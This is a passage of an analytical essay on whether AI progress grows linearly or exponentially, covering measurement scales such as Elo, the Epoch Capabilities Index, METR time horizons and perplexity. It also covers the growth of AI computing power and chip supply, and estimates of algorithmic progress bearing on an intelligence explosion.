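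Naam agrees that AI can become superhuman in fields where answers are easy to check, including formal mathematics and parts of programming. He doubts that this extends to the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks a self-sustaining loop would need. His estimate describes a period when people still direct most AI research, so it could quickly become outdated if Patel is right. But fifty times as much work would not be enough by itself. If the rate of discovery grew only as the tenth root of research effort, that much work would make discoveries arrive about 1.5 times as fast.

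## Whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends on how it is measured

Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power relies heavily on one survey, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The survey collected data from five computation-heavy fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, it plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. A good fit means that exponential growth in computing power brings linear growth in performance.

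In chess data from 1957 to 2019, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. In weather forecasting, the average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by a third of a degree. At that rate, removing one more degree would take a thousand times as much computing power.

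The evidence from the other fields is weaker. The protein result rests on five data points, and the oil result covers only BP, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or unreliable. The fits also don't isolate computing power, since algorithms improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom IBM beat with a supercomputer. But IBM's engineers expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed alone, so the figure of 242 is probably roughly right.

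Thorstad infers from these results that exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power. This is correct if ability rises with the logarithm of computing power. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a chess program rated 2,000 would need about eight such increases to reach 4,000, another 17 to reach 8,000 and another 33 to reach 16,000.

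However, Thorstad overgeneralizes by drawing the same conclusion for any ability that grows less than proportionally with computing power. If ability rises as the square root of computing power, for example, exponential growth in computing power still produces exponential growth in ability, at half the rate. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws of this kind to the same data, and the power laws fit about as well as the logarithm does. The exponents are very small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, as in chess, performance doubles only when computing power rises about a millionfold.

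### Chess on three scales

Doubling a chess rating has no clear meaning, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction about who wins. The predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, and each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them.

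Programs in the chess data gained 37.6 points a year on average, or 400 points in a little under eleven years. The table, which ignores draws, shows a program that improves at this pace against an opponent who never improves.

| Years | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 below | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 11 | 400 below | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 21 | Equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
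| 32 | 400 above | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 43 | 800 above | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won follows an S-curve. Chess programs' odds of winning grew by about 24 percent a year and quadrupled with each tenfold increase in computing power.

Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure. But he also asks that the measure support the argument for an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who concludes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent has to explain why that kind of intelligence should bring a proportionate ability to design AI. Similarly,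 a chess program that wins at 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 is ten times stronger on Ord's scale, but this is no evidence that it has ten times as much of any ability useful for research. Changing the scale therefore undermines Thorstad's evidence for linear growth, but it provides no evidence that the ability to design AI grows exponentially.

Chalmers had already noted that rescaling can make his argument succeed or fail. Suppose each new system makes half as many mistakes as the last. Accuracy might rise from 50 percent to 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent. Chalmers's induction fails on this measure, because the gains halve each time and accuracy never exceeds 100 percent. But the average number of questions per mistake goes from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, doubling each time as the induction requires.

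### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. Scaling laws are equations, fitted to many training runs, that describe how the loss falls as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The loss usually follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduces it by about the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase reduces the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

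Thorstad points out that this falls short of the proportionality that Chalmers needs, and that a shortage of any one input can hold back the whole process. Both points are correct for the loss, but the laws predict only how well a model will predict text, not whether it will be able to debug a program or prove a theorem. An 11 percent reduction in loss could bring a trivial improvement in research ability or a very large one, so measuring that improvement requires testing what models can do.

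### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

Single tests of ability soon become useless because models reach nearly full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

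score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Rearranging the equation shows that the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is e^(α(C − D)). Capability on this scale is therefore a logarithm of odds, just as Elo is. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies this ratio by 1.7 a year on the benchmark that sets the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated C without using dates or computing power, so the straight line they found over time is a real regularity. But if they had reported e^C instead of C, the fit would have been identical and the graph would have shown exponential growth.

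The size of a unit is also arbitrary. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to those two, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had gained only 6 points a year. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter. The trend implied a score of about 168 by then, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. That hints at faster progress, but one model is not enough to establish it.

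METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes skilled people if an AI system can complete it at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict it fairly well from their capability score:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each equal step in capability therefore multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The next table applies this formula to Epoch's trend line, using the two anchor models to convert between the scales.

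| Date | Trend in the Epoch index | Gain over the year | Implied time horizon (September 2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137 | | 1 |
| September 2025 | 151 | 14 points | 9 |
| September 2026 | 166 | 14 points | 80 |

The last row extends the formula beyond the models that Ho and colleagues had, so the figure of 80 is only a rough guide, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact number. Over the same two years, progress is linear when measured by the index and exponential when measured by the time horizon, which doubles about every four months. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's figures to compare them with the index on a roughly linear scale.

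The doubling time has also shrunk. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the index had sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40 percent in October 2024. A 40 percent speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

These breaks are better evidence than the shape of either curve. A smooth change of scale can gradually bend a straight line, but it can't create or remove a sudden change of speed. It also can't alter the percentage size of that change, because it stretches the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. The choice of scale therefore doesn't explain why one estimate is 90 percent and the other 40. The two measures cover different skills and both estimates are noisy, but both indicate that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. One such break is still compatible with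 exponential growth at one rate before it and a faster rate after it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2.5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws.

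On OpenAI's main test data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to less than 2.3. These changes are small, but the models went from fluent conversation to new results in mathematics. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

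Perplexity can also miss large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Epoch's index puts the two models 27 points apart, about two years of progress at the recent pace. Most of that gain came from reasoning and training after the initial stage, neither of which perplexity captures.

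Some of the flat stretch could be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period. If a passage has a total loss of 90, its loss per token is 0.9 when it is divided into 100 tokens and 1.0 when it is divided into 90 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries about artefacts in the shape of the graph, but doubts that they explain it.

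Another difficulty is that some of the loss is unavoidable, since no model could predict every word of a text. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the limits that Pachocki concedes. If the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the model has eliminated 16 percent of its avoidable loss if the unavoidable part is 0.3, but 40 percent if it is 0.6. Nobody knows the true value, so equal drops in loss may reflect larger and larger gains in ability. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 could therefore represent an even greater gain than the graph suggests.

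OpenAI also wants to use perplexity for regulation. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested using it, alongside other evaluations, to set thresholds that developers could pass only with adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He argued, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. Perplexity stayed nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on it would have registered almost none of the progress between those models, which supports Kaplan's first objection.

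A scale with a natural zero would remove some of the arbitrariness, but progress on it could still be described as linear or exponential. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes such a scale for puzzles in which a model must find the rule behind a sequence. The difficulty of a puzzle, in bits, is the length of the shortest known description of the rule plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Each additional bit doubles the search that a general method would need to find the rule. If a model gains ten bits a year, its progress is linear in bits, but the search a general method would need to match it grows exponentially, by a factor of about a thousand each year.

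### What a change of scale leaves intact

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line and doubly exponential growth into an exponential. But it doesn't change whether growth is singular, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. For example, when the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10) reaches 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, but both become infinite in year ten. Ord concludes that researchers looking for singular growth don't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

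This holds only if both measures can rise without limit. Suppose a system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 in year five, 100 in year nine and infinity in year ten, following the same hyperbola multiplied by ten. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

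METR's time horizon could behave in a similar way. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete the kinds of computer tasks in METR's tests at any length, but it might still be worse than people at creative work or at learning from experience or from few examples. Ord also doubts that such a measure could drive singular growth, because it tracks the length of the tasks a system can handle, while an explosion requires rounds of design to become faster.

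### Which claims of linear progress carry weight

A straight line on the Elo scale or the Epoch index is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the same progress is exponential in the odds of winning or in METR's time horizon. Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress is therefore ambiguous without a scale. If the Epoch index keeps rising by 14 points a year, both Lambert and someone who predicted that time horizons would keep doubling every four months could claim to be right.

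Claims about how much computing power an improvement takes are more informative, because the amount needed to get from one fixed level of performance to another does not depend on the numbers we attach to those levels. If reducing the error of a weather forecast from three degrees to two takes a thousand times as much computing power, that remains true whatever scale we use to measure accuracy. Thorstad's argument is strongest as a claim that each further improvement people care about takes many times more computing power and research effort than the last. The question is then whether AI can increase the supply of both faster than the amount needed rises.

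Comparisons of time are equally robust, because they don't require putting a number on the level a system reaches. If AI packs three years of progress into one, a system reaches a level in one year that would otherwise have taken three. The most useful measurement for the feedback loop is also a comparison of time, namely how much sooner the next improvement arrives when a better system does the research. A chess rating, a benchmark score or a loss helps predict an intelligence explosion only to the extent that researchers can connect it to this speedup.

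## How fast computing power has grown and what has sustained it

Computing power is easier to measure than capability because it has a natural zero and a natural unit, calculations per second. Whether it grows linearly or exponentially therefore does not depend on a choice of scale. It has grown exponentially for more than fifty years, but only because people put exponentially growing effort and money into it.

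### Moore's law and the effort behind it

Intel's 8008 processor of 1972 had 3,500 transistors. Apple's M1 Ultra of 2022 has 114 billion, according to the website Future Timeline (2019, updated in 2022). That is 25 doublings in 50 years, the pace of Moore's law. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives almost the same pace, a doubling every 2.03 years, from an average of 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. Apple made the M1 Ultra by joining two chips, which makes the growth look slightly faster. Counting only one of them gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

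The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* To measure effort, they added up the research spending of the main chip makers and their equipment suppliers, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. The result, an "effective number of researchers", is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This corrects for rising salaries and treats money spent on laboratories and machines as if it had paid for more people.

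By this measure, research effort grew about 7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. The number of transistors kept growing at a constant percentage rate only because research effort grew exponentially. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in many other industries.

The historical figures imply that each doubling of transistor counts took 14 percent more research than the last. If chip makers had faced the same increase but kept research effort at its 1971 level, they would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21 or 22. Transistor counts would have risen 1,100-fold instead of three-million-fold. Growth would have been slower than exponential, and the next doubling would have taken almost eight years.

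### The growth of computing power for AI

The computing power available for AI has grown much faster than Moore's law, and the rate depends on which part of it one measures.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the best chips | 1972–2022 | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
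| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity of all chips sold to run AI agents | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

The third row is the best guide to the supply of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that this quantity grew about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

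Capacity to run agents matters most for research capacity, because it determines how many AI researchers the existing chips could run at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' calculating speed grew only 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch AI modelled an agent that keeps 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones with each request. Such work depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its calculating speed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation improved all three, and by Epoch AI's model one GB300 chip can do as much of this work as eight of the older H200s.

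That jump is unlikely to repeat soon. The move from the GB300 to the Rubin generation should bring a gain of about 2.2-fold. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold a year if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The index also describes the hardware's theoretical capacity. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput.

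The computing power used in training runs has grown fastest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that it grew 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018: each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long and bought chips that were 1.4 times as fast. Together, these account for growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which does not fully explain the fivefold growth since 2020.

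Two sources of this growth, longer training runs and the concentration of more chips in one place, are temporary. If a training run took 100 days and runs kept lengthening 1.5-fold a year, they would take more than two years after five years, and a model would be obsolete before it was finished. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months; the supply of new chips doubles every nine. Neither the length of a run nor one project's share of the world's chips can rise indefinitely, so growth in the computing power used for training runs must eventually slow to that of the chip supply.

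### Better chips, more chips and more money

The supply of computing power can grow because each dollar buys more of it or because companies spend more dollars. Epoch AI estimates both for each quarter from 2023 to 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Adding up the quarters gives these totals:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
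|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in 2024. In 2025, better chips contributed more than higher spending, because most buyers switched to Blackwell. (The last column is above the 2.5-fold trend partly because Epoch AI fitted that trend to a later period.) Performance per dollar improves in spurts, so its average growth over the three years is a better guide than its growth in 2024 or 2025 alone. That average is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66.

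At that rate, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year for the computing power of new chips to grow 2.5-fold a year. If spending had stayed constant, the computing power bought each year would have grown only a little faster than Moore's law. Like Moore's law itself, the rapid exponential growth of AI computing depends on an exponentially growing input.

More money buys better chips as well as more of them. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance. In the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance of each chip have both grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues that Heffernan cites. The two can grow at different rates over short periods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped 65 percent more of the chips it makes for Google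 in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Computing power per chip rose 21 percent, so the increase in the number of chips contributed much more to the growth.

Lower chip prices could also provide a one-time gain in computing power per dollar. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin.

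### How long exponential growth can last

Spending seems to be the closest limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they must borrow, draw on savings or earn much more. If their spending grew 1.7-fold a year from its 2026 level, it would equal today's entire world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in less than ten years.

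Revenue from AI can postpone this limit. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is currently growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This is already a kind of feedback loop, since better AI attracts money that pays for more chips. But once AI spending takes up a large share of the economy, it can grow only about as fast as the economy does.

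Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because chips become more efficient. Heffernan cites a 1.34-fold improvement a year. At that rate, computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year would need about 1.9 times as much electricity each year. Epoch AI put AI's demand in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. If the figure is 30 gigawatts, four more years on this trend would raise it to about 360, roughly three quarters of what the United States now uses on average. If the trends found by Pilz and colleagues continued, the leading supercomputer in 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

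Chip factories may be a tighter constraint than power stations. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expected the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips. He did not expect power to hold back the United States. The bottleneck has already moved within the chip industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025 it was fast memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors, not the processors themselves.

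AI chip production could also grow quickly by using production lines that already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, the chip industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that factories can easily switch between designs. By comparison, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Once few suitable lines remain to convert, growth in the number of chips will depend on new factories, which take years to build.

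The present rate of growth is likely to run into shortages of money, machines or electricity well before it reaches physical limits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, estimates that chips could become about 100 times more efficient within the present technology, and about a million times more efficient in total before they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy required to erase one bit of information. If efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year, the hundredfold gain would take about 16 years and the millionfold gain about 47. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

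### What linear growth would look like

Total computing power sold would start to grow linearly if the computing power of the chips sold each year stopped rising. After a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth, each further year would add the same amount, about 92 percent of all the computing power sold before sales leveled off (ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92).

This differs from a freeze in spending. With a constant budget, companies would still buy more computing power each year, because chips would keep improving. The next table compares the two cases with the present trend, without accounting for chips that wear out.

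| Years from now | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Constant spending, chips improve 49% a year | Constant sales of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 98 | 16 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 120 | 10 |

In the first year, linear growth is not much slower than the trend. By the fifth year, it leaves the stock of computing power at less than a seventeenth of what the trend would give. The stock's annual growth under linear growth falls from 92 percent in the first year to about 20 percent in the fifth and 10 percent in the tenth. Constant spending would produce much more computing power, and growth would stay exponential for as long as chips kept improving at the same percentage rate. For computing power to grow only linearly, companies would have to cut their spending every year or chips would have to stop improving.

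If chip sales stayed constant, computing power would eventually stop growing, because each year's new chips would only replace an equal number of old ones. If every chip lasted six years, the stock would level off at about 5.5 times its starting size. Epoch AI's estimates don't account for chips being retired, because this makes little difference while sales are growing fast. Linear growth in computing power over decades would therefore require chip sales to rise.

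If returns to research in software are above 1, AI progress could become explosive on any of these paths, though sooner with more chips.

### Whether AI could restore the exponential

If money and factories can no longer sustain the current growth in computing power, AI might sustain it by improving the chips or building more of them. In the chip-technology loop that Forethought describes, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, ASML and the chip maker TSMC. In the chip-production loop, robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories.

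| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design | All work on building and running factories |
| Delay in each round | Months to adapt factories, many months to make the chips | Years to build new factories |
| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | About 65 percent | About 80 percent |
| Room for growth | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

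The probabilities are judgements that Forethought calls very rough, and they don't account for regulation or war. The case for the chip-technology loop is that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings in computer performance per dollar. Data on Moore's law show about the same ratio. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about 4.2 times, while transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. That ratio is far above the threshold of one.

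AI research labour alone would achieve less than that, because the historical effort also included laboratories and test equipment. Further improvements may also be harder to achieve as chips approach physical limits. Forethought lowers its estimate for both reasons but still thinks returns above one are likely. The margin is large enough to make that plausible, but nobody has measured how much extra thinking would achieve in chip research without more equipment.

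If spending stopped growing, chips would have to improve 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold for sales of computing power to keep growing at the present rate. Chip technology would have to progress about 2.3 times as fast as it does now, which is not an extreme speed-up. At that speed, the hundredfold improvement available within the present technology would last about five years, and the full millionfold about fifteen.

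The delays matter most at the start. Suppose AI designed a chip ten times better than today's, and factories could make it in the same numbers. Once the factories had adapted their production lines, they would double the world's total computing power in about six weeks, because current sales are so large relative to the existing stock. Adapting the lines would take months, so it would slow the loop more than making the chips would. An improvement that needed a new kind of machine from ASML would take much longer.

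In the chip-production loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so growth is exponential even if the robots never get better, and super-exponential if they also improve their own designs. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Exponential growth of this kind could still be slower than today's. If robots and factories took two years to double in number, chip production would also double every two years. To match the current 1.7-fold annual growth in spending, they would have to double about every 16 months. Growth is fast today because companies are redirecting money and factories that already exist, and robots and factories that had to build everything themselves would start without that advantage.

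Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then production. Chip designers pass much of their specialised knowledge from one person to another, which leaves little data for training AI, and AI can test new hardware only by running physical experiments. Robotics has also advanced more slowly than other parts of AI. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software and chip design together are too weak to make progress accelerate, so an explosion has to wait for automated factories. The explosion would begin at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, then speed up until effective compute doubled within months or less.

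## Whether AI algorithms improve faster than new ideas get harder to find

An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires returns to research (r) above 1. To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both rates are uncertain enough that reasonable estimates of them can put r above or below 1.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

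Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed score. If that amount falls from 100 units to 4 in two years, efficiency has risen 25-fold, or fivefold a year. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Early work dealt with image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, became the standard reference for language models. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, it found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain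 each year, which most later writers round to three.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be higher. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several from 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated threefold a year, Ho and colleagues sixfold in their work on the Epoch index, and Aaron Scher about twentyfold. The essay's best guess is tenfold a year, including training after the initial stage, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

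The range is so wide partly because few developers now publish how much computing power they use. Comparing individual AI systems can therefore give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. Repeated every month, that gain would compound to 244-million-fold a year. Statistical models fitted to many systems avoid such extremes but need strong assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this is false and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

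Simpler comparisons support the estimate that algorithms improve a few-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That comparison leaves out reasoning training and other later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

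### Why falling prices overstate the gain

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, which matters more for the size of an AI workforce than the cost of training one. But prices also fall for reasons other than better algorithms.

Chips get cheaper, and sellers may accept lower profit margins. Developers can also spend more on training to save on running costs, for example by training a small model for much longer until it matches a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computing power in training can cut the amount needed to run the model about tenfold. With a fixed stock of chips, the extra training would take computing power away from running AI researchers or experiments.

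In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms, using prices for models with public weights. As Tadepalli reports, they attributed about a 1.3-fold yearly gain to cheaper hardware. On a test of graduate-level science questions, they attributed a further 3.2-fold gain to algorithms, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Together these gains would make prices fall about fourfold a year. If the same rates applied to Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, another factor of three would have to come from pricing and heavier training. This split is rough because the studies cover different models and periods.

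### How much of the gain depends on scale

If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it rose about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain with new algorithms alone, since the two models have fairly similar designs. One possible explanation is that some inventions save more computing power as developers build larger models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older designs with and without particular inventions. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, each tenfold increase in operations multiplied its advantage by about 2.6.

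They then extrapolated their results to 10²³ operations, where the inventions they examined had together raised efficiency 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes accounted for a factor of 2,700, mostly from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. All the other inventions together contributed a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years, or about 9 percent a year.

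Growth in computing power can therefore be mistaken for progress from new ideas. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with scale at the measured rate, and training runs grew fivefold a year, its relative efficiency would almost double every year even if researchers invented nothing.

If computing power stopped growing, that source of progress would disappear, but a new invention as good as the Transformer would still bring its full benefit at whatever scale developers had reached. The eight-year doubling time for efficiency implied by the scale-independent gains alone is therefore too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as showing gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Freezing computing power at today's level would not by itself reduce new inventions to the value they would have on small models.

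Slower growth in computing could make new algorithms harder to find. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in scale may have made some algorithms easy to discover because they had not worked on smaller systems. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas looked good in small tests but failed in large ones.

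The results on scale are themselves uncertain. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the figures for large models are extrapolated 100,000-fold. The experiments also did not test better data or later stages of training.

Better data could explain much of the remaining progress. One example is distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the training computation. Studies usually exaggerate the efficiency gain from distillation by leaving out the computation used to train the large model. Other data improvements might continue without more chips. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before its essay even though training runs grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

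### How to calculate r

In the standard model, if research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Therefore:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

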